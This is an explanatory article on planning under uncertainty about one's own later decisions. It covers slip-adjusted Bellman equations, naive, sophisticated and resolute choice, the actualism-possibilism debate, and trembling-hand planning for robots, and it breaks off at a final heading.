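# Robust planning under uncertainty about one's own future decisions

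## Planning when later choices may go wrong

Robust planning under uncertainty about one's own future decisions is the problem of choosing a first step when its value depends on later choices that the same agent may get wrong. For example, a chess player may have to choose between a sacrifice that may win by force, but only if the player finds a string of exact moves afterwards, and a duller move that keeps a small, safe advantage. Work on the problem comes from automated planning, reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards which actions to take), game theory, and the philosophy of practical reason, and researchers in these fields do not always read each other's work.

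Much of this work responds to a standard way of valuing a step, in which the planner reasons backwards from the end and assumes it will take the best available action at every later choice.

### How a standard planner values a step

The mathematician Richard Bellman set out the method in the early 1950s. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) considers processes in which each decision changes the state of a system and the result guides the next decision. Bellman argued that comparing the returns from every possible sequence of decisions becomes unmanageable after even a moderate number of stages, and close to impossible when a decision fixes only the odds of its results. His alternative rests on what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining ones "must constitute an optimal policy" for the state it produced. The planner therefore solves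 the problem for every state with one stage left, uses those answers to solve it with two stages left, and continues back to the present. At each stage it compares only the immediate options, because a single number already represents the value of everything that follows.

The usual setting for this today is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made up of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, payoffs, and transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after the agent acts). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The value of a state is the expected total payoff from that state onward, given a policy for all later choices.

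The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s is the current state and a is an action available in it. V(s) is the value of the state, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there and then continuing. The operator maxₐ takes the highest value over the available actions. R(s, a) is the expected immediate payoff. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to the next state s′, and the sum Σ runs over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less, though it can be 1 in a problem with a fixed end.

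*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) illustrates the equation with a two-state world. State A is hard ground, state B is sand with food on it, and the agent can move or stay in either. Moving from A reaches B with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in A. Staying in A leads to B with probability 0.1. Staying in B always succeeds and earns a reward of 1 each time, and nothing else is rewarded. With γ = 0.9, staying in B forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving from A is then worth about 8.78 and staying in A about 8.01, so the best policy is to move to B and stay there.

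The 10 is a forecast of the agent's own conduct, and it is right only if the agent, once in B, chooses to stay on every later occasion. This forecast enters the equation through V(s′) on the second line. V(s′) is itself a maximum over the actions available in s′, and it contains further maxima over the actions after that. Santana states explicitly that the equation calculates an action's value as if the agent will take the best possible action in every future state.

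The assumption that later choices will be optimal has a decent defence. If an agent can find the best action today by solving the equation, and it has ample computing time, stable aims and reliable control over its own actions, it can solve the equation again tomorrow, in whatever state it has reached, and will then act as it forecast. Bellman's principle is also correct about optimal policies, whoever is planning, but it gives no reason to think that a particular agent will follow one. The agent may be tired or short of time when the later choice comes, or its control program may have a fault.

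When the planner has reason to expect something other than the best, the repair to the equation is small. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes policy optimization, which looks for the best policy, from policy evaluation, which works out what a given policy is worth. For the second task one replaces the maximum over actions with an average, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. Call a later action a slip if it differs from the one the plan prescribes and the cause lies in the agent and not in the world. Let ε, the error rate, be the probability of a slip at one later choice. If the plan prescribes the best action, a later state is worth

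V(s) = (1 − ε) maxₐ Q(s, a) + ε D(s)

where D(s) is the average value of the actions that a slip would produce. The values inside Q must allow for slips too, all the way to the end. The maximum has not gone, since the agent still aims at the best action, but it now counts only for the share of occasions on which the agent hits it. To fill in ε and D(s) the planner needs an error model: an assumption about how often it slips, where, and towards which actions.

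If the agent in Santana's two-state world picks the wrong one of its two actions a tenth of the time, the value of B drops from 10 to about 8.40 and that of A from 8.78 to 7.29. The advice stays the same, since moving from A is still worth more than staying there (7.36 against 6.66). A mistake in this world means a few turns without food, after which the agent can walk back.

In other cases, the possibility of bad later choices changes which action is best now. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, describe a deterministic world with three states and two actions, l and r. If the agent always chooses well later on, r is the better action in state y, worth 75.8 against 74.9. But learning programs sometimes act at random to discover what their options yield. If the agent does this half the time, it will sometimes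 take a bad action in another state, z, which makes l the better choice in y, by 58.8 to 58.6. The example proves that such a reversal can happen, but it shows little about how often, because the margin is tiny and the rate of random action very high. Singh and colleagues add that the gap can be larger in other environments. Random exploration is deliberate, unlike a slip, but the calculation is the same because the chance of a bad later action lowers the value of a step whatever the reason for that action.

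The same choice arises in programs that learn values from experience. In Q-learning, as Murphy explains, the program updates its estimate for an action using the best action in the next state, whereas a related method, SARSA, uses the action the program will actually take there. Singh and colleagues point out that a robot that learns with SARSA in a dangerous place tends to avoid regions where a random action could do serious harm.

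### Three sources of later failure

A plan can go wrong at a later step because the agent chooses the wrong action. It can also go wrong without such a mistake, if the right action has an unexpected result or if the agent's goals have changed by then and it no longer wants what the plan was meant to achieve.

*The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) carefully distinguishes errors in which action the agent instructs from errors in how the environment executes a correctly instructed action. (LTLf is a logic for stating goals that unfold over a finite number of steps.) Its first example is a chess player who, out of nerves or stress, makes a move he did not intend. The error is entirely in the instruction, because the move is executed exactly as he made it. The second example is a robot building an arch from blocks, which may pick up a different block from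 the one it meant to or put it in the wrong place. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (1999) had studied the opposite case, noisy effectors, where the agent gives the right instruction but what happens next is uncertain.

A standard planner already allows for the second kind of failure. In Santana's example, the agent that tries to leave A and stays put has chosen correctly, but its action has failed, and the 0.2 in the transition probabilities accounts for that. In Bellman's example, the owner of a delicate gold-mining machine must decide each day which of two mines to use it in, knowing that each mine carries its own risk of wrecking the machine for good. The solution weighs these risks exactly but assumes that the owner will always send the machine to the right mine.

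For a long time, planning research dealt with uncertainty about the world and paid hardly any attention to the agent's own unreliability. In *Planning for Contingencies*, Pryor and Collins list the assumptions classical planning programs made about the world: that the planner knows the starting conditions in full, that every action has a predictable outcome, and that nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. Pryor and Collins wanted to relax these assumptions, because a planner that relies on a forecast of sun won't pack an umbrella and so can't use one if it rains. Their program Cassandra therefore wrote plans with branches. Some decisions have to wait until the agent is carrying out the plan and can see, for instance, whether a road is blocked, so Cassandra included explicit steps for gathering the information and making the choice. But the plans still relied on the agent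 to perform the steps labelled for its situation once it knew which situation it was in, and made no provision for an agent that sees the road is blocked and takes it anyway. As late as 2024, Yu and colleagues could report only two earlier planning papers that touched on errors in the agent's own decisions.

If choosing the wrong block leads to a different arrangement of blocks, a planner can treat the wrong choice as a chance event in the world and solve an ordinary MDP. Yu and colleagues do this for worlds where actions have deterministic results. However, wrong choices and physical failures call for different remedies. An agent can prevent some wrong choices by removing options in advance, as a person does by leaving a credit card at home, but this does not stop a wheel from skidding. The two kinds of failure also require different evidence. Two agents in the same workshop face the same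 loose blocks but may choose wrongly at quite different rates, so a planner must estimate its own error rate from its own record.

Random slips are a poor model of changed aims. A student who planned to become a doctor and drops out of medical school to paint has departed from the plan, but has not mistaken one action for another and, judged by the new aims, has nothing to correct.

### The ten-step example

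A simple example shows how quickly small error rates add up. An agent can take a sure payoff of 0.8 now, or go on and face ten more choices in a row. It receives 1 if it gets all ten right and 0 if it makes any mistake. There is no discounting, and every action always has its intended effect.

The standard planner begins at the tenth choice, where the right action yields 1 and the wrong one yields 0. It takes the maximum, so the state at that choice is worth 1. The right action at the ninth choice leads to this state, so the state at the ninth choice is also worth 1, and the same holds for every earlier choice. Going on is therefore worth 1, which is more than 0.8.

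Now suppose the agent slips with probability ε at each of the ten choices, independently of the others. The expected value of continuing is then 1 − ε at the tenth choice, (1 − ε)² at the ninth, and (1 − ε)¹⁰ at the first.

| Error rate at each choice | Value of going on | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | go on |
| 1% | 0.904 | go on |
| 2% | 0.817 | go on |
| 3% | 0.737 | take 0.8 |
| 5% | 0.599 | take 0.8 |
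| 10% | 0.349 | take 0.8 |

The two options are equally good when (1 − ε)¹⁰ = 0.8, which gives ε = 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 2.2%. An agent that chooses correctly 97 times in 100 should therefore take the sure payoff. The tolerable error rate falls as the number of later choices grows, from 20% with a single later choice to about 0.22% with a hundred.

Suppose instead that the agent never makes a mistake, but each correct action has a 1% chance of failing because of an equipment fault. Continuing is again worth 0.904, and the standard planner calculates this value correctly because the transition probabilities include the risk. It would value continuing at 1 if the same 1% risk came from the agent's own choices.

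The example is harsh in that no slip can be mended. If the agent could survive one slip out of ten and still collect the 1, then at an error rate of 5% going on would be worth 0.914 instead of 0.599, and it would be the better option again. So a planner needs to know not only the error rate but also what a slip leads to and whether the agent can recover from it.

An agent that misjudges its own error rate can lose by being either overconfident or too cautious. Under the original rules, where any slip is fatal, an agent that slips 5% of the time but believes it never does will go on, for an expected payoff of 0.599, when it could have had a sure 0.8. An agent that slips only 1% of the time but believes the rate is 5% will take the 0.8, when going on had an expected payoff of 0.904. Near the switching point the loss is small. For example, an agent with a true rate of 2% that assumes 3% loses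 less than 0.02. At the extremes, overconfidence can lose the agent up to 0.8 and excessive caution no more than 0.2, but these limits depend on the sure payoff and would be reversed if it were 0.2 instead of 0.8.

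## Predicting one's later choices or deciding them

The planner in the ten-step example assigns a failure rate to its own later choices and works out whether the attempt is worth the risk, as an engineer would with a worn part. But one might think that an agent that foresees a bad choice could simply decide not to make it. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether an agent may treat its own later choices as facts to forecast. Nearly all their examples concern weak will, where a person knows the right choice and expects not to make it. Extending the debate to honest error, as when a chess player tries to find the winning move and picks another, takes a further argument.

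### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives less weight to satisfactions that are further off. He found that, even when nothing unexpected happens, this person will keep to the plan only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion with every unit of delay. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the later decision confirms the earlier one. With any other pattern of discounting, the person will generally abandon the plan that looks best today. Strotz supposed that most people start out giving extra weight to the very near future, which is why they often resolve to start saving next month.

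A small decision tree shows the problem. Suppose an agent gives full weight to today's costs and benefits and half weight to all later ones. On Monday it can sign up for a course for a fee of 1. If it signs up, on Tuesday it can skip the coursework or do it, which takes effort worth 8 and brings a benefit of 14 on Wednesday. If it doesn't sign up, it gets a benefit of 2 on Wednesday from something else.

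| Course of action | Value as seen on Monday |
|---|---|
| Sign up, then work | −1 + ½(−8 + 14) = 2 |
| Don't sign up | ½ × 2 = 1 |
| Sign up, then skip | −1 |

By Tuesday the agent has already paid the fee, and it now counts the effort in full because the effort is due that day. Working is worth −8 + ½ × 14 = −1 and skipping is worth 0, so the agent prefers to skip.

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow through. It signs up on Monday expecting 2, skips on Tuesday, and ends with −1, the worst result in the tree. A sophisticated chooser forecasts its later choices and plans around them. It predicts that it would skip after signing up, so it doesn't sign up and gets 1. A resolute chooser signs up, does the work on Tuesday because it adopted that plan on Monday, and gets 2.

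Strotz described the first two of these agents. He called the naive one a spendthrift and named the sophisticated one's method consistent planning, which means finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Peter Hammond gave a starker example in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976), in which a person would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, but would not want to stop after starting. The naive chooser becomes an addict, while the sophisticated one never takes the drug. Edward McClennen named resolute choice and gave its main defence in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), arguing that an agent able to hold to its plans does better by its own standards than one that can only plan around its expected failures.

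The sophisticated chooser corrects the Bellman equation in the same way as a planner that allows for slips. To do so, it needs a self-model that predicts its own later actions.

The agent can also try to change what it will do, which Strotz called precommitment. Suppose that on Monday it can bind itself to forfeit 2 on Tuesday if it skips. Skipping is then worth −2 on Tuesday and working −1, so it works and avoids the forfeit. A sophisticated chooser would give up almost 1 on Monday for this arrangement. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought that people do not bind themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they prefer to keep their options open.

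The resolute chooser gets the full 2 without any of this, which raises the question of why a rational agent would ever do otherwise. Strotz answered that it isn't rational to follow a plan merely because it was the best one at an earlier date. On Tuesday the agent prefers to skip, so McClennen needs to explain why Monday's preference should still count.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning if you had the intention, whether or not you later drink. By noon you will already have the money or not, so drinking will only make you ill. Because you can foresee this, it seems you cannot form the intention, even though you would benefit from having it.

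As Hinchman explains in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, Michael Bratman separates the toxin case from ordinary temptation by asking how the agent will look back when the plan is over. The agent in the course example can reasonably hold to its plan on Tuesday because on Wednesday it will be glad to have worked and would have regretted skipping. The toxin drinker, however, will regret drinking. Hinchman accepts this contrast but argues that the test should be whether the agent would regret having trusted its intention if it looked back from a future that continued its present outlook, not whether it actually expects regret. For example, someone about to join a cult that will teach him to hate his parents can firmly intend to spend a loving week with them first, even though he expects to regret that week ever after.

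Even when resolve is rational, an agent may not have enough of it. An agent that signs up, resolves to work and then gives in does as badly as the naive chooser. If the chance that it will work on Tuesday is p, signing up is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which beats not signing up only when p is above two-thirds. So an agent that hopes to be resolute still has to forecast whether it will follow through.

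### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have disputed the same question in terms of obligation. Their standard example goes back to Holly Smith (1978), but the version that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) is the best known. As Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, retells it, a friend and colleague has written a good but murky book, and Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review it. The case rests on five premises:

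1. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, because he would bring out merits that other reviewers would miss.
2. The second-best outcome is that he declines and leaves the review to somebody else.
3. The worst outcome is that he accepts and does not write it, because then there is no review at all.
4. He is able to write it. He has a vice and not a compulsion, and nothing outside him stands in the way.
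5. If he accepts, he will never write it, and he knows this.

Actualists compare what would actually happen after each choice. They conclude that he ought to decline, because accepting would lead to no review and declining to a mediocre one. Possibilists conclude that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action within his power. They grant that he is unlikely to write the review, but, in Baker's summary of their view, "No one ever said ought implies is likely to."

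The two camps agree on what he can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), they disagree about whether accepting and writing is an option that matters for his obligations if he would not carry it out.

Critics of possibilism point out that it can require a step that foreseeably leads to the worst result. Its verdict ignores what the agent will do next, so the harm from following it grows with the stakes. Jackson and Pargetter add that a possibilist who expects to drink too much tonight could not even treat that expectation as a reason to book a taxi. Christopher Woodard makes the same point about self-interest. A woman who is afraid of flying would do best to buy a plane ticket and board, but she would not board even if she bought the ticket. It is hard to believe that her not boarding is irrelevant to whether she should buy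 it.

Possibilists have replied by distinguishing two obligations. The professor has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional one to decline given that he won't write. Fred Feldman, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, answers the objection that any sensible friend would advise the professor to decline. He argues that the best advice can be false. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what he hears, and lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. These replies may rescue possibilism as an account of obligation, but they concede a good deal about planning. The professor is his own adviser when he decides how to answer the invitation, and the conditional obligation is the one he can use.

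The usual objection to actualism is that it excuses people because of their own bad dispositions. The professor's laziness frees him from a duty that a more diligent colleague would have. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could refrain on both days, and only his own will prevents it. Actualists must say that he ought to kill one person today.

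Possibilism has this problem too. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe a man who could play video games tonight and give to charity tomorrow, but who will give only if he spends tonight reading moral philosophy, which bores him. Since playing and then giving is among the best courses open to him, possibilists must permit him to play. Their view ignores what he will do, so it gives him no reason to take a precaution against his own apathy.

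Baker thinks that neither side can win by exposing the other's absurd results, because ordinary morality is itself inconsistent. It includes the claims that foreseeing our own wrongdoing can give us a decisive reason to avoid a situation, that acting on a decisive moral reason is justified, and that our own future wrongdoing never justifies a lesser wrong now. In one of his examples, adapted from Jennie Louise, a worker named Sarah can save everyone in a power plant by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it, and if she tried, she would freely let go and run, leaving everyone to die. If she sounds the alarm instead, half will survive. Baker denies that she can justify letting half her colleagues die by saying that she would otherwise have let them all die. Yet if she reaches for the lever, as the possibilist recommends, nobody survives.

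### Attempts to keep both verdicts

Jackson and Pargetter tried to accommodate both views by making obligation relative to a set of options. If the options are accepting and declining, the professor ought to decline. If the options are whole courses of action, he ought to accept and write. He cannot do both, but he can avoid violating any duty by accepting and writing, because it would then be false that he would fail to write after accepting, and the duty to decline would lapse. The drawback is that he ought to accept and write even though it is not true that he ought to accept.

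Baker objects that Jackson and Pargetter's account does not fit how people give advice. He imagines a bad loser at tennis who will punch his opponent if he goes up to shake hands. If one adviser tells the man to walk away and another tells him to shake hands peacefully, they seem to contradict each other, but on this account both are right and are answering different questions. The man also has to do one thing or the other, and he cannot tell from the account which question to ask.

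Securitists answer that question by counting an act as an option now only if the agent could secure it by what they intend now. Smith (writing as Holly Goldman) proposed an early version in 1978, and Douglas Portmore developed the view in 2011. On this view, if a sincere decision today to write the review would get it written, and the professor would fail only because he would accept without meaning it, he ought to accept and write, since the obstacle is an intention he can drop immediately. If he would fail to write the review no matter what he resolved today, he ought to decline.

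Securitism answers the objection to possibilism, because it never requires the professor to do something that will lead to a failure he can't now prevent. It only partly answers the objection to actualism. An agent can't use a bad intention as an excuse if it could give up that intention now, but it can still use a more deeply rooted vice as one. If no resolution the murderer could make today would stop him from killing ten people tomorrow, securitists, like actualists, must tell him to kill one. Critics including Timmerman and Jean-Paul Vessel have raised this objection.

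Jacob Ross found another odd consequence of Portmore's account. In his example, a woman of good character knows that kidnappers will corrupt her and that in five years she will kill either one person or two, depending on what she intends now. When the time comes, she will be able to refrain from killing anyone. On Portmore's account, it is permissible as of now for her to kill one person then, but it stops being permissible when the time arrives. Ross therefore makes her obligation at each moment depend on what she can control at that moment, so that she ought never to kill anyone. His amendment separates the prediction an agent needs for its present choice from the standard its later choice must meet.

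Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, defend hybrid views with two moral "oughts". In a later chapter, Timmerman applies the idea to people trying to do the most good. An act is right if it belongs to the best series of acts the agent could perform, but the agent should decide what to do now by considering what it would actually do later. The professor should therefore decline, even though declining is wrong. This answers both objections, because his vice doesn't excuse him and he avoids the disaster. But it implies that an agent should do something wrong, which some philosophers will find no better than the original dispute. For a planner, the hybrid view recommends the same choice as forecasting, and the two differ in whether the agent is accountable for the choice afterwards.

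### When a forecast becomes an excuse

Even if an agent is entitled to forecast its own conduct, it can do so dishonestly. White opens *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* with a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend reports this as if he were talking about somebody else, without defending the idea. White sees this as bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for refusing to own one's freedom. But he also describes someone who would like to ring his mother on Mother's Day and knows from experience that he will end up saying something cruel. Sending an email instead looks like a responsible way to handle a known fault.

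The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi would rule out both forecasts. They argued that the probability of your choosing an option has no place in deciding whether to choose it. If you are wondering whether to get out of bed, the fact that you will probably stay there is no reason to get up or to stay. White agrees but observes that the argument covers only the choice you are making now, so a prediction of what you'll say on a phone call can still bear on whether to make it.

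Berislav Marušić makes a broader charge, which he calls epistemic evasion. He argues that if it is up to the caller how he speaks to his mother, he should decide how to speak to her, and that by looking for evidence of what he will say, he treats the matter as out of his hands. White replies that in making the forecast, the caller concedes only that no decision he makes before dialling will settle how he behaves, because he will probably abandon it once they are talking. He can accept this and still hold that the cruel words would be his own free choice, for which he would be to blame.

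A natural conclusion would be that an agent should just compare expected values, using honest estimates of how likely its own later acts are, as Jackson came to recommend. An agent who does this may still have reason to try when failure is likely. White describes a criminal outside a police station who expects to walk out again without confessing. Confessing may matter so much, and going in may have so little downside, that he should go in anyway.

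White nevertheless thinks that the expected-value view permits too much. In one of White's examples, Pierre has promised to keep a friend's embarrassing secret. He is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly tell it one day, so he tells it now, while it will make him popular. In another, a patient on a strict diet expects to break it soon and so accepts a slice of pizza at lunch. If these forecasts are right, Pierre and the patient would gain little by waiting, but White thinks they are giving in to a fault early rather than managing it.

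To separate these cases from the phone call, White compares three courses of action: the best one, a second-best one, and the bad one that the agent would probably end up with if it tried for the best. The agent may choose the second-best course only for reasons that do not also favour it over the best course. Sparing the mother's feelings is such a reason, because a kind phone call would spare them too. Pierre cannot appeal to his popularity, because it was always a reason for telling the secret, and loyalty to his friend had already outweighed it. He may act to limit the damage from an expected lapse, but the lapse does not justify pursuing a benefit that he ought to have given up. By this standard, Professor Procrastinate may decline so that his friend's book gets some review, but not so that he can have a free month.

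It is unclear how much the rule adds to expected value. Few people can be sure that they will betray a friend, and by speaking now Pierre gives up any remaining chance of staying loyal, which an expected-value calculation should count against speaking. White stipulates that this chance is slight, but readers' intuitions may not reflect that. White is unsure about a related case, in which a smoker named Patty is trying to quit but keeps her last pack so that she won't waste ten dollars if she relapses. Throwing it out would make a relapse less likely, and White suspects that such supportive acts should take priority over saving the cost of failure. He concedes that the expected benefit of quitting might explain this by itself.

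White also notes that his rule would exclude nothing if all reasons came from a single value. The ordinary MDP fits this case because it measures every outcome on one payoff scale. In the ten-step example, an agent that takes the sure 0.8 is pursuing the same kind of payoff that made going on attractive, so White's rule gives it no reason to feel ashamed.

### From weak will to honest error

Professor Procrastinate will know each day that he should be writing, and he could write if he sat down to do it. A chess player who makes a mistake five moves after a sacrifice may be trying as hard as she can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy briefly mentions that an agent can also fail to follow through because of ignorance, a lack of dexterity, or an inability to understand what it will have to do, but it focuses on character flaws because they drive the dispute.

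Resolve helps little against honest errors. In the ten-step example with an error rate of 3% per step, the naive agent goes on, expecting 1, and gets 0.737 on average. The sophisticated agent takes 0.8. The resolute agent goes on, determined to make every choice correctly, and also averages 0.737. Resolve can stop an agent from reconsidering its plan, but this agent fails because it makes mistakes while trying to follow the plan.

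The charge of bad faith no longer applies either. White's problem arises only if the agent knows, or is in a position to know, how to do each thing that the best course involves. Someone who speaks no German can make every sound in a German compliment to the cook, but giving the compliment is not up to him in this sense. Likewise, playing the winning move is not up to a player who can make any legal move but has no way of working out which one wins. If she declines the sacrifice because she expects to make a mistake later, she isn't excusing a choice that she could simply make differently. Securitists would agree with her, since no intention she could form now would secure the winning sequence.

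Baker would go further and treat weak will the same way, suggesting that self-control may be an imperfect skill like throwing darts. A darts player is not free to hit the bull's-eye, only to throw in a way that sometimes hits it, so the most anyone can demand is a good throw. On this view, the bad loser at tennis is free to breathe deeply and try to calm down, with some chance of success, and going up to the net is a real gamble. This would make forecasting legitimate in both cases, but Baker acknowledges the serious drawback that people who give in to temptation were never, strictly speaking, free to resist it.

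Other philosophers would not take even honest mistakes as given. A possibilist with a broad notion of ability can argue that the chess player is able to make each winning move in turn, so the whole sequence is within her power and she ought to begin it. This is a claim about objective obligation, which depends on all the facts, including ones she does not know, and it does not help her choose a move. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman has defended a version that uses expected value and considers only acts an agent can perform intentionally, which brings his view much closer to the forecaster's.

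Baker reports an objection from Michael Smith about the darts model. Smith holds that an agent who succeeds often enough, though not always, is fully able to do the thing in question. On this view, a strong player who overlooks a move she would usually find was able to find it, and the mistake is her own failure, not a feature of her circumstances. Smith may be right about whether to blame her, but counting her as able does not raise her chance of finding the move, which she has to consider before making the sacrifice.

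Marušić's complaint matters more in practice when slips come from haste or inattention. An agent that predicts it will overlook something, when it could decide to check, treats the outcome as settled although it is still partly up to the agent. In the ten-step example, if checking each choice halved the error rate from 3% to 1.5%, going on would be worth 0.860. Checking and going on would then beat the sure 0.8 as long as the checks reduced the payoff by less than about 0.06 in total. A planner that treats its 3% error rate as fixed takes the 0.8 and never considers the checks.

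## Random slips built into the search

An agent that checks its work and takes sensible precautions will still make some mistakes. If it can estimate how likely they are, it can include them in its search for a plan by valuing each option as something it intends to do but may fail to do.

### The value of an intention

Let err(a′ | s, a) be the probability that the agent takes action a′ in state s when it intends action a. The slip-adjusted Bellman equation is then

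V(s) = maxₐ Σ err(a′ | s, a) Q(s, a′)

where the sum runs over every action the agent might actually take. The planner calculates Q(s, a′) from R(s, a′) and the values V(s′) as before. The maximum now ranges over intentions, because the intention is all that the agent controls. For an agent that never slips, err is 1 when a′ = a and 0 otherwise, and the equation reduces to Bellman's.

In a search tree, a standard planner alternates between decision nodes, where it takes the maximum over its options, and chance nodes, where it averages over what the world may do next. The slip-adjusted planner puts a further chance node after each of its own decisions. There it averages over the actions that the intention may produce. To find the value of a state s, it proceeds as follows:

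1. If s is an end state, return 0. If the search has reached its depth limit, return a rough estimate of the value of s.
2. For each action a′ available in s, run this procedure on every state that a′ can lead to, and combine the results into Q(s, a′).
3. For each intention a, average the Q values from step 2, weighting each by err(a′ | s, a).
4. Return the highest average, and record the intention that produced it.

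Suppose an agent takes either a shortcut or a longer route, then chooses between two actions. After the shortcut, the right action gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one 0. After the longer route, the rewards are 9 and 8. A standard planner values the shortcut at 10 and the longer route at 9. If the agent takes the wrong action 20% of the time, the state after the shortcut is worth only 8, while the state after the longer route is worth 8.8. The agent may also slip when choosing the route, with the same probability, so intending the longer route is worth 0.8 × 8.8 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.64, and intending the shortcut is worth 8.16.

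The reversal comes entirely from the later choice. The chance of a slip in the current choice shrinks the difference in value between the two intentions from 0.8 to 0.48, but it is still better to aim for the better action. This holds whenever the agent is equally likely to slip whatever it intends, and equally likely to slip to each of the other actions, unless it slips so often that it would do better to choose at random.

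When slips follow a pattern that a single error rate doesn't capture, however, the agent may do best to aim at something other than the best action. Suppose three buttons in a row are worth 9, 10 and −50 from left to right, and an agent hits each neighbour of the intended button 5% of the time. Aiming at the middle button is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 9 − 0.05 × 50 = 6.95 on average. Aiming at the left one is worth 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 10 = 9.05, because a slip from there can only land on the middle.

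The chance nodes add little computation to an exhaustive search, which already evaluates every action and can use the same Q values for every intention. But many planners save time by skipping unpromising actions, and a planner that may slip into one of those actions has to evaluate it too.

Random slips also change the form of the plan. If every action has only one possible result and the agent never errs, a list of actions is a complete plan. After a slip, the list no longer fits the situation, so the agent needs a policy that also covers states it never meant to enter.

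The equation also assumes that the agent notices its slips. V(s′) is the value of the state the agent actually reaches, and the agent can count on that value only if it knows which state that is. A typist who sees a wrong letter can delete it, but a chess player who has misread the board will keep choosing moves for a different position.

### Trembling-hand planning

Yu and colleagues built this error model into planning for goals that unfold over time, such as putting the base of an arch in place and then the top. Their planner takes as input, for every state and intended action, a probability distribution over the actions available in that state. In one example, the agent takes the intended action with probability 0.9 and two others with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. These probabilities can vary with the state and the intended action, but not with what the agent has done before, so they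 do not capture fatigue. The probability of a slip also does not fall automatically when a mistake would be serious.

When every action has one certain result, the planner solves an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions as the original problem, except that choosing a means intending a. The probability of moving from s to s′ is then the total probability of all the actions a′, intended or not, that lead from s to s′. Yu and colleagues prove that a strategy maximizes the chance of reaching the goal in this MDP if and only if it does so in the original problem.

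The method translates the goal's logical formula into a finite automaton, a machine whose current state records how much of the goal the agent has achieved. It then pairs each automaton state with each state of the world. The agent achieves the goal by reaching any pair whose automaton state marks the goal as complete, and standard algorithms can calculate the highest probability of reaching one.

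The problem is harder when someone else can interfere. In their main example, the arch-building robot shares its workspace with a person, who may move the blocks after each of the robot's actions. The planner has probabilities for the robot's slips but none for the person's moves, so it averages over the slips and assumes the worst about the person. If F(s, a′) is the set of states that the person can bring about after the robot takes a′, the value of a state is

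V(s) = maxₐ Σ err(a′ | s, a) min V(s′)

where the minimum runs over the states s′ in F(s, a′), and V is the chance of completing the goal. Suppose the robot performs the intended action with probability 0.9, after which the person can choose between states worth 0.8 and 0.5. With probability 0.1 it slips, and the person can choose between states worth 0.6 and 0.2. The intention is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47. A planner that let an adversary choose the slips as well would value it at 0.2.

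This model is called a Markov decision process with set-valued transitions, because each probability is assigned to a set of next states rather than to a single state. It is easier to solve than more general models with uncertain probabilities, because the planner only has to find the lowest value in each set instead of searching for the worst probability distribution at every state and action.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on arches of two to six blocks. They limited the number of times the person could interfere, because a person with unlimited moves could always undo the robot's work. They also assumed that the robot risked a slip whenever it moved a block, but not when it did nothing. In the run they illustrate, the robot places a green block correctly, then tries to put a blue block next to it but misplaces it. The person drops a red block into the gap to obstruct the robot, but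 the robot removes the red block and eventually finishes the arch.

The results concern the size of the problem and the time a laptop needed to solve it. For five blocks they were as follows:

| Moves allowed to the person | States | Time to build the model | Time to find the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,724 | 3.2 s | 46 s |
| 5 | 2,586 | 7.0 s | 132 s |
| 8 | 3,879 | 15.8 s | 347 s |

The number of states slightly more than doubled, but the time to find a strategy rose more than sevenfold. Yu and colleagues could handle even these sizes only by excluding physically impossible arrangements, such as one block in two places. The experiment shows that a planner can compute slip-adjusted strategies for small assembly tasks. It doesn't show how much the adjustment helps, because it includes no success rates and no comparison with a robot that ignored its slips.

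Later work extends the same kind of model to goals without an end point, such as patrolling an area indefinitely. In an example from *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), a robot moves to the intended place with probability 0.8 and to each of two wrong places with probability 0.1, while its target moves in ways that have no known probabilities. The 20% chance of error applies to the robot's movement rather than its choice of command, but the equation is the same.

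### SARSA, Q-learning and the cliff

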